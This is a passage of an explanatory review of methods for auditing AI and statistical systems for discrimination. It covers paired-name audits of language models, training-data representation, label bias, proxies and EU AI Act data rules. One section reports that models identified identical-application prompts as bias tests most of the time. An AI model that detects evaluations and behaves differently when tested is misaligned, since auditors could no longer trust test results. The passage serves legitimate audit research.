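Lukk proposed that audit format could explain much of the disagreement between studies. He gave 14 models fictional requests for financial help under different names. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 between claimants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the name and $121 if other differences disguised the test.

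Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each domain, they presented each of 12 profiles under 40 names, so every group had exactly the same qualifications. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed.

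The researchers' main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether Black job applicants did better relative to White applicants under rating than under ranking. They found almost no difference, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. They also planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men). None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

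In hiring and lending, Black applicants got ratings about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale. Each result would be statistically significant on its own, but chance alone would produce about two such results in 36 tests. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a small, real advantage would also fit the data. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much above half a point.

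A null result means little if the test could not have detected a bias. To check this, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured the larger ones well, finding 0.48 where they had added 0.50, but could not tell the two smallest, 0.05 and 0.10, from zero. They then collected enough additional hiring rankings to show that any penalty for Black applicants was at most 0.052 places, which is smaller than the largest ranking penalty Lukk had found, 0.067 places. In lending and triage, they could not have detected a penalty of that size.

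Vohra and Ravikiran's results are only loosely comparable with Lukk's. His 0.067 figure was for Asian names, and he found no ranking penalty for Black names, so their main test looked for a reversal in a group where Lukk had found only half of one. They also let the models declare ties. If forcing a model to rank equal candidates produces some of the bias, their design would not show it.

The order of the list had a clearer effect than any name. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average. Measured in standard deviations, that is about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, but the difference between the two effects is uncertain, so the data don't establish that position matters more than race. An employer could reduce the effect of order by ranking the list several times, shuffling it each time.

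The researchers also showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four identical applications under names that signalled different races, the models described it as a test for bias 89% of the time, and 100% of the time when the question was multiple choice. They also gave all four candidates the same rank, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. Identical applications deserve a tie, so this form of test provides no evidence for or against bias.

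Mixing stronger and weaker applications hid the purpose much better, and the models mentioned bias testing only 2% of the time. In the multiple-choice version the rate was 70%, but it was also 74% for lists with no racial contrast, so the listed options probably suggested the answer.

When the team reworded the instructions as a check, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But the check was flawed because its schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

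The result is good evidence that these five models have little or no bias by name in short, simple hiring prompts. It is much weaker evidence about longer prompts, signals other than names, or a particular company's system. Most requests also had the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a small rerun of two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black applicants shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

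### Getting an answer from fewer requests

Sending forty thousand requests costs money, and a system may limit how many an outside auditor can send. The auditor also has to repeat the tests when developers update their models.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of résumés an auditor needs. If the résumé screener keeps flipping at the rates in the example above, McNemar's statistic will reach 3.84 after about 380 pairs. Reaching the same threshold with separate groups of men and women would take more than 2,100 résumés from each. An auditor who tries to reduce the number further by checking after every pair and stopping once the statistic passes 3.84 will get far more false alarms than one in twenty, because each check is another opportunity to pass the threshold by chance.

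In adaptive querying, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next request. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating how much better a scoring system ranks people in one group than in another, where good ranking means giving higher scores to the people who deserve them. The auditor starts with a small sample of the system's scores and trains two stand-in models to imitate them. Both must match the known scores closely, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible, so the true gap probably lies between their two gaps.

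The auditor then tests the real system on the inputs where the two stand-ins disagree most, because those answers narrow the range fastest. The auditor retrains both stand-ins with the new scores and repeats these steps until the range is narrow enough.

In a test on online comments, using a system the researchers had deliberately given a severe bias, this method needed 144 requests to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. The saving was smaller when GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, where the method needed 340 requests and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the method needed 148 and ordinary sampling 212.

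The method also requires a large pool of examples with known right answers and group memberships, which most hiring auditors don't have. It measures a gap between groups, so an auditor who wants to know whether a name caused a decision still has to send pairs. The same idea could help auditors choose which pairs to send, but Hartmann and colleagues did not test that.

### Whether changing a name changes race

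Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they had changed names, not race. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name. The names might also have signalled social class, but the researchers found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the average education of mothers who gave their children that name.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a deeper objection that choosing better names would not fix. A paired test assumes that one can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. But most scholars claim to see race as a social category made up of a history of slavery, segregation and unequal institutions, and on that view race affects what everything else on a résumé means. For example, an employer may read the same high-school diploma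 differently for a Black applicant and a White one, because segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools.

If a researcher removed all such differences, according to Kohler-Hausmann, only a bare marker such as skin colour would remain, and disliking that alone would be no more troubling than disliking freckles. Racial discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of what the marker has come to mean.

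She still thinks paired tests can be evidence of discrimination, because most people already agree that applicants with these credentials should be treated alike, whatever their race. That agreement is a moral judgment, and people don't always share it. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people will disagree about whether the employer discriminated, even though the test changed only the applicant's sex.

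One reply is that the test changes what the employer believes about the applicant's race, and that this belief is what matters. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study cause and effect, and note that many of them equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks it is simpler to say that the test changes a signal of race. The auditor then doesn't need to know who sat on the hiring committee or what they believed. If a name mainly signals race, and changing it changes the outcome, that is evidence of racial discrimination. This account suits software better, since an auditor can change a signal without deciding whether a language model perceives anything. Weinberger grants that whether something counts as a signal of race is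 partly a social and moral question.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends the stronger claim that race itself can be a cause. It gives the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson and because it is red, which are the same cause described at two levels. Race could likewise be a general description of many particular facts, such as names, ancestry and how other people treat someone. Nobody can change a person's race without changing some of those facts, but changing an object from red to blue also requires changing its shade. The researcher has to state which facts make up race, and others can then dispute the list.

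American courts need some version of paired testing to work. As Mossé and colleagues note, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the test for job discrimination is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

The replies show that a paired test can still provide evidence that a signal affected a decision. But the auditor must still choose which signals to change, and that choice can decide the result. In Keita and colleagues' study, an auditor who counts "empathetic" and "decisive" as part of how employers recognise sex would report the whole salary gap, while one who counts them as qualifications would report about half of it or less. A null result is limited in the same way, because five models that treat Emily and Lakisha alike when only their names differ could still treat them differently when their writing differs too.

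## Diversity and representation in the training data

A paired test can show that a name changes the résumé screener's decisions, but not where the screener learned to treat the two names differently. An auditor with outside-the-box access can look for the cause in the training data. People often suspect that the data were not diverse enough, which can mean at least four things.

Suppose the screener learned from 10,000 past applications, of which 1,000 came from people over 50. The absolute number of examples from this group is 1,000, and their share is 10%. If people over 50 make up 25% of the applicants the screener will judge, they are underrepresented in the training data. Equal balance is a different standard, which would require as many applications from older people as from younger ones, regardless of who applies. Variety is how much the 1,000 applications differ from each other.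 If they all came from drivers at one depot, the screener has learned little about older people who apply for office jobs.

A dataset can improve on one of these without improving on the others. The builders could balance the data by using each older person's application nine times, but they would still have applications from only 1,000 older people. If they added 90,000 applications from younger people, the older group's share would drop to 1% while its size stayed the same.

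### How scarce examples raise a group's error rate

The number of examples matters because small samples contain misleading patterns. If half of the older people with a certain certificate are good workers, the rate in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and in a sample of 2,000 by about 1. A screener trained on only 20 could easily learn that the certificate predicts poor work.

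A group's share of the training data matters because the training objective usually adds up everyone's mistakes. Suppose the training program chooses between two rules for 900 applicants who trained in the country and 100 who trained abroad. Rule A misjudges 10% of the home-trained applicants and 40% of the foreign-trained ones, which makes 130 mistakes. Rule B misjudges 20% and 15%, which makes 195. The program picks A, although it is much worse for people who trained abroad. With 500 applicants from each group, A would make 250 mistakes and B 175, so the program would pick B, and more of the mistakes would be about home-trained applicants.

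A flexible model can avoid this trade-off by learning a separate rule for each group, if its inputs show where applicants trained. It then needs enough foreign-trained applicants in its training data to learn their rule, so their number matters more than their share.

If the same rule works for both groups, data from one can stand in for data from the other. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when this happens. They fine-tuned trained models (trained them further) on a smaller dataset of fixed size, varying one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. One model sorted handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Its accuracy on each colour hardly depended on how many digits of that colour the fine-tuning data contained. But its accuracy on low digits fell sharply when the data contained few of them, and the same was true of high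 digits.

Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by the model's activations, which were similar for red and green digits but less similar for low and high ones. They measure the separation between two groups as a total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that their activations fall in any given region, among examples with the same correct answer. If the distance is at most ε and developers retrain only the model's last layer, then changing the groups' shares has a limited effect:

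|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

The guarantee is loose, because the two colours were about 0.085 apart, which would allow a group's accuracy to change by 17 points, far more than it did. Better evidence comes from real chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, where groups that were further apart were also more sensitive to their share of the training data. An auditor needs white-box access to measure the distance between groups.

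### Gender Shades and what followed

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is a major source of the belief that unrepresentative data cause discrimination. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

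Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the companies' updated programs and published the results in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. Public criticism seems to have made companies fix the problem.

These results are weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers tested the programs from outside and never saw the training data. Microsoft said it had both expanded its data and improved the classifier, so the drop in errors doesn't show how much the new data contributed. The study's firmest lesson is about test data, since a test set with few darker-skinned women would have hidden the failure.

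### Removing a group from the training data

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the causal claim by damaging the training data in controlled ways in seven datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. They left the test data unaltered, so any change in the results came from the damage to the training data.

In each dataset they identified a historically disadvantaged group and removed 20%, 80% or all of its members. In separate runs they kept everyone but flipped some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, for example by recording people who repaid their loans as bad risks. They also measured how strong the proxies in each dataset were by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. The score is the probability that, given one person from the group and one from outside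 it, the classifier correctly identifies which is which, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table shows the gap between the two groups' true positive rates in percentage points. A positive gap means the model recognised a smaller share of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group than in the other group. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes from the gap with unaltered data.

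| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% removed | 100% removed | 20% of labels flipped | 100% of labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21* | 21* | 55* | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29* | 43* | 63* | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local violence), non-White | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67* | 0.98 |
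| Folktables (employment), non-White | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 3 | 6* | 9* | 48* | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), darkest skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16* | 28* | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group made no significant difference in any dataset. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, and for unmarried people it narrowed the gap. The figures come from logistic regression, a simple scoring method, for the five tabular datasets and from neural networks for the two image datasets. Other models and fairness measures gave broadly similar results.

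Ceccon and colleagues describe the gap as roughly constant in all the datasets, but for women in the Adult data it grew from 8 to 21 points. The results are also better evidence about the effect of a group's share of the data than about the effect of having few examples. The X-ray data cover 30,805 patients, so the researchers still had about 2,300 women to train on after removing 80% of them. In the German credit data, the gap varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 13 points) that a moderate effect would have been hard to see.

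Flipping labels did much more harm. When a fifth of the favourable labels were flipped, the gap widened significantly in four of the eight comparisons. In the Adult data, mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much harm as leaving out every woman.

This suggests that adding more people from a group can backfire if their labels are biased. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out altogether reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest case was unmarried people, where leaving them out reduced the gap by 13 points.

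The effect of the bad labels on the group depended on proxies, the other inputs that reveal who belongs to it. In the COMPAS and Folktables data, where these inputs revealed race only weakly, even flipping every favourable label produced no significant change. A model can't learn to treat only one group less favourably if its inputs don't reveal who is in that group. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed this by removing the inputs most closely linked to the protected attribute one at a time, and found that flipped labels widened the gap between groups less as the proxies weakened. In Folktables, however, the gap was small even though the model had learned to predict too few favourable outcomes for everyone, which lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group as well.

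The experiment shows that wrong labels combined with strong proxies can do more harm than leaving people out of the data. It doesn't show how often each problem occurs in practice, because the researchers chose how many people to remove and how many labels to flip. The unaltered data may also have contained biased labels. COMPAS, for example, records arrests, and police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime.

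Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to treat the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-annotated data from disadvantaged groups for testing before using it for training.

### Mixed results from medical imaging

Medical images are useful for checking how representation affects accuracy, because researchers can vary who is in the training data and often have a reliable diagnosis to compare against. Alloula and colleagues found that a chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when its fine-tuning data included no older patients as when it included only older patients. But a skin-lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

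They then fine-tuned two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing them by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy for those groups by 2 or 3 points. This result could be predicted from the activations, which differed more by angle and procedure than by sex or race. Developers with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect images taken in more varied conditions. The researchers warn that their groups were coarse, so a null result for White and non-White patients doesn't rule out a problem for a particular ethnic group.

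The sex of the patients did matter in a study of skin images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to recognise malignant lesions, using data that ranged from all male to all female. The standard model performed better for men than for women when its data were all or mostly male. It performed about equally well for both sexes when the data were balanced or 95% female, although the 95% female data included fewer than 200 images of men.

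Age followed a different pattern in the same study. The models were most accurate for the youngest patients whatever the age mix. In the dataset weighted towards older people, about 120 training images came from patients aged 50 or under and about 820 from patients over 80, but the models were still more accurate for the younger group. Lesions may be harder to classify on older skin, in which case collecting more images of the same kind would not fix the gap. The study has five runs per condition and no significance tests, so its smaller differences could be noise.

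The effect of a training set's demographic makeup can also depend on the model. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025), Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues tested programs that outline a small structure deep in the brain. They trained each program on one group at a time, using Black women, Black men, White women or White men. Two methods, ANTs and UNesT, were more accurate on people of the same race as those in their training data. A third, nnU-Net, was about equally accurate whether or not the race matched. Each neural network was trained on only about 30 images, so the results may not carry over to larger datasets.

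Those errors could also mislead medical research. When an expert outlined the structure by hand, its measured volume differed by race. Only one of the models trained on a single group produced measurements that still showed this difference.

A group's share of the training data does not always predict how well a system works for that group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) examined AI assistants that interpret chest X-rays, using a dataset with more than twice as many White patients as Black ones. The assistants nearly always performed best for Black patients. Raumanns and colleagues cite an Alzheimer's classifier that worked much better for women than for men, although its developers trained it on equal numbers of each.

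*FairGen* (2026) narrowed the gaps between groups by adding skin images, brain scans and chest X-rays from a generative model to the training data. In one comparison, a score for how well the classifier ranked male patients rose from 0.71 to 0.74, which brought men much closer to women. This is consistent with the null results above, because those experiments removed or swapped people, while synthetic images can increase both the amount and variety of data.

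Alloula and colleagues' explanation fits much of this evidence, since the dataset's composition should matter when a model processes two groups differently and has few examples of one. The other studies did not measure how differently their models processed the groups, so the explanation is only plausible for their results. For an auditor, a skewed dataset is a reason to test the system on the underrepresented group, but not proof that the system fails that group.

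### Inspecting a dataset

An auditor usually starts by comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the population the system will be used on. That population depends on the system's purpose. For example, the training data for a résumé screener for nurses in one city should reflect the people who might apply for those jobs, who may differ a lot from the national population.

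The auditor should also count each group's favourable and unfavourable labels. In the version of the Adult data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31% of men but only 11% of women earned more than $50,000. A dataset can therefore contain many women but few examples of women with the favourable label.

The number of people who share a combination of traits falls quickly as more traits are added. Suppose 40% of the screener's 10,000 past applicants are women, 10% are Black, 10% are over 50 and 5% are disabled. If these traits are unrelated, about two applicants will be disabled Black women over 50. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this sparsity as one reason methods that rely on demographic groups stop working when developers consider several attributes at once.

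Counting the people in each demographic group doesn't show whether the data cover the conditions in which the system will be used. In medicine, these conditions include the scanner, the hospital and the angle of the image. For a résumé screener, they might include the type of job, the layout of the document and the country where the applicant studied. The auditor can break these conditions down by demographic group to find, for example, that nearly all the women in the data applied for administrative jobs.

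In 2021 Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet recording why people created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and what it is suitable for. A datasheet can include information that counts don't show, such as why one branch's applications are missing. Its value depends on how honestly and carefully it was filled in.

Ceccon and colleagues point out that most documentation methods are qualitative, and propose adding a "data bias profile" with three measurements. The first, the representation difference, is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For older applicants in the résumé screener's data, it would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Proxy strength is the score in the table above.

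The profile's measure of label bias is called the separation difference. It starts from the idea that biased labels make deserving and undeserving people harder to tell apart. The auditor trains an ordinary model on the data and calculates how often it ranks a person with a favourable label above a person with an unfavourable one:

separation difference = ½ [(R(a,a) − R(d,d)) + (R(a,d) − R(d,a))]

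Here a is the advantaged group and d is the disadvantaged group. R(a,d) is the chance that the model ranks an advantaged person with a favourable label above a disadvantaged person with an unfavourable label, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A high value suggests that the model separates people with favourable labels from people with unfavourable labels less well in the disadvantaged group.

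When the researchers deliberately added each problem to the data, the matching measure rose and the others stayed fairly flat, except in COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels. The profile also predicted when a remedy would work. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap for unmarried people in the Adult data, where proxies were strong, but had almost no effect in Folktables, where they were weak.

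The profile has no thresholds for what counts as too much bias, so for now it is mainly useful for comparing datasets. It also doesn't show whether the labels are wrong or the groups really differ, so an auditor who finds a high separation difference would still have to investigate how people produced the labels.

The test data need the same inspection. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) notes that a group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data too, so an auditor can't distinguish a real gap from noise. If a test set contains 20 sick patients from a group and the model detects 16 of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. The paper considers enlarging the test set with synthetic patients. This reduces the noise, but the result is only as good as the generator, which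 may have been trained on few real patients from the group.

### When nobody recorded the groups

Many datasets don't record race, disability or even sex. The most reliable remedy is to ask the people in the dataset, or at least a random sample of them, for this information. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the results will be misleading. This was also a risk in the pymetrics data.

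Another option is to have a classifier guess people's demographic groups. *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025) used a classifier called FairFace to assign a race, sex and age group to photographs of people at work. The collection's creator had reported that 91.1% of the people in it were White. Even a good classifier can distort figures like that. If it correctly labelled 95% of White people and 95% of non-White people, it would label 13% of the collection non-White instead of 8.9%, and about a third of the people it labelled non-White would be White. Guessing race from a face also assumes that appearance is enough to determine it.

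Masroor and colleagues train a model without demographic labels by grouping medical images by appearance and training the model to perform evenly across those groups. They report that this also improved fairness between demographic groups. They still needed test data with patients' demographics to check this, so the method reduces the need for such records but does not remove it.

Pre-training text raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Most web pages don't give their authors' race or age, and there are too many pages to read. An auditor with access to the text can take a random sample and classify it by language, dialect, source and the people it mentions. A sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate any share to within about one percentage point. To find rarer things, such as a particular surname next to a particular occupation, the auditor can search the whole collection.

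These counts are harder to interpret than a column in a hiring file. Text about a group may come from people outside it, and many mentions don't help if most of them are hostile. A model can also pick up some traits from data that look innocuous to any reader.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of these checks for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

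Article 10 requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This is closer to the idea of share, and it does not require equal balance between groups. Providers must also assess whether they have enough data, which concerns number, and account for the place and setting where the system will operate, which requires some variety.

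The duties also cover labels. Providers must follow appropriate annotation practices and state what they assume the data measure. They must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Given Ceccon and colleagues' results, these duties may matter more than representativeness. However, the researchers complain that the law does not define how a provider should show that it has done enough.

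To check for racial bias, a provider may need to know people's race, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the exception for bias checks into a new Article 4a. The article lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to those responsible for other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. It also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make it hard to involve an outside auditor.

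The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as résumé screeners, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

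If a vendor builds a résumé screener on someone else's language model, the amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. It is still unclear how much these agreements will reveal about the pre-training text.

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases like "sufficiently representative" into something a company can check. The Commission asked for them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the last update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

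## Labels, proxies and the goal the model is trained towards

A model can learn to discriminate even when its training set includes plenty of people from every group, because it learns to predict whatever the label records. If managers rated women lower than men for the same work, a résumé screener trained on those ratings will learn to predict lower ratings for women.

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. This is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone making a biased judgment about an individual.

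### A health tool that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, objective and scores, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

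Black patients effectively had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The tool did not receive patients' race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, less trust in doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a tool that predicts cost accurately will underestimate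 how ill Black patients are.

The tool predicted cost accurately. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who compared the predictions with the label would have found almost nothing wrong. False positive rates, precision and other measures that check decisions against the label have the same weakness, because they are calculated as if the label were correct.

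The researchers then trained three new models on the same kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
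| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending. The choice of label is therefore partly a decision about what the programme is for, since a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the model that predicts cost.

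The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily produce that difference.

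### Why deleting the attribute doesn't remove its influence

Deleting sex from a screener's inputs does not stop it from treating women worse if the other inputs reveal a person's sex.

Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women applied to the company, and recruiters invited 60% of the men and 40% of the women to interview. The builders use the invitations as the label and delete the sex column. One remaining input records whether the applicant has ever taken a year or more out of work. Half the women and a tenth of the men have done so. The recruiters ignored these breaks, and no other input predicts who got an invitation.

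| | Men | Women | Invited in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 50 | 250 | 130 of 300, or 43% |
| No career break | 450 | 250 | 370 of 700, or 53% |

People with a career break were invited less often, so the training program gives them a lower score. If the screener accepts everyone whose predicted chance of an invitation is above 50%, it accepts 90% of the men and 50% of the women. The selection-rate ratio is then 0.56, worse than the recruiters' ratio of 0.67, because the cut-off accepts everyone without a career break and rejects everyone with one, although their predicted chances differ by only ten points. The screener also rejects the 50 men with career breaks, whom the recruiters had treated like any other men.

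The career break alone scores 0.70 on Ceccon and colleagues' measure of proxy strength, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Three unrelated clues, each as revealing as the career break, would together score 0.86, and a real résumé contains many more than three. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a person's address often makes race easy to predict, and that choice of vocabulary can reveal gender.

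The health tool seems to have relied on such clues. Its inputs, which included detailed past costs, must have contained some information about race or access to care, because its estimates of Black patients' costs were about right. Without that information, it would have overestimated those costs.

The builders could also delete the strongest proxies, which helped in some of the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues studied. But many proxies also contain useful information about the job. Kleinberg and colleagues add that when several inputs overlap, as neighbourhood and high school do, training keeps whichever subset predicts best. So an auditor who finds that a model doesn't use race can't conclude that race plays no part in its decisions.

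### When seeing the attribute helps

Deleting the attribute can even make the result less fair. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that asks for letters from applicants' high school teachers. If some teachers write weaker letters for Black students than for equally able White students, a model without data on race has to treat all letters alike and will underestimate the Black students. A model with that data can learn that Black students got better college grades than their letters suggested, and correct for this.

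They also report a simulation based on the records of 4,274 White and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges, using test scores and school grades rather than letters. The simulated college admitted the half of the students with the best predictions, and could adjust how many Black students it took. When 14% of the admitted class had a college grade average below 2.75, the class was 7% Black with a model that didn't use race and 19% Black with one that did. The model without race did worse because it applied the same relationship between school records, including test scores, and college grades to everyone, although that relationship differed for Black and White students.

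The correction works only if the label is sound. In the example of the teachers' letters, the letters are an input and the college grades are the label, so the model can learn from the grades that the letters underrate Black students. If professors also marked those students down, the letters would seem accurate. In the career-break example, the label itself, the recruiters' invitations, is biased, and restoring the sex column would make the discrimination worse. The screener would learn that men had a 60% chance of an invitation and women 40%, and it would accept every man and no women. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the bias lies in the inputs or in the label before judging whether a model should be given the attribute.

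The law may rule out the correction anyway, because a model that uses letters differently depending on an applicant's race treats applicants differently because of race. In 2019, Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to be very uncomfortable with this, but thought the discomfort might be a mistake. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

### Dividing a gap among its causes

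Kleinberg and colleagues turn their proposal for tracing a disparity to the builders' choices into an equation:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

D is the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's average. The other letters stand for four ways of scoring the same applicants:

- f is how well they would really do the job.
- g is the outcome that the builders chose as the label.
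- h is the ideal prediction of g from the inputs that the builders chose.
- t is the score that the trained screener gives.

Suppose men would outperform women by 2 points out of 100, perhaps because they had better access to job training. Managers' ratings show a gap of 8 points, so choosing ratings as the label adds 6. The inputs only partly reveal sex, so an ideal prediction from them has a gap of 6, which is 2 less than the gap in the ratings. The actual screener has a gap of 9, so the training procedure adds 3, perhaps because the training data included few women. The screener's total gap is 2 + 6 − 2 + 3 = 9 points.

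An auditor can investigate the label by retraining the screener on other outcomes the company has on file, such as sales, and seeing how the gap changes. Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost and illness as labels in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking the inputs by comparing them with what similar firms collect. For example, a company might record the ranking of each applicant's four-year college but collect nothing comparable on two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates.

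To check the training procedure, the auditor can train a new model from the same data, label and inputs. If the new model is much more accurate than the company's screener, the builders were careless or hid something. The auditor can also invent a dataset in which Black applicants are the more productive group and run the company's training program on it. If the resulting screener still prefers White applicants, someone has probably built in a preference.

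Retraining can't reveal everything, because the performance records cover only the people the company hired. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only the women who interviewed badly. The company's records will then show women performing worse than men with similar résumés, even if every figure is accurate, and the data won't include the interviews that would explain the pattern. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

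The equation's main weakness is that nobody can observe f directly. Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against diagnoses and blood tests, but an employer that has only managers' ratings can't separate the first two terms, so it can't tell whether the women did worse or the managers marked them down.

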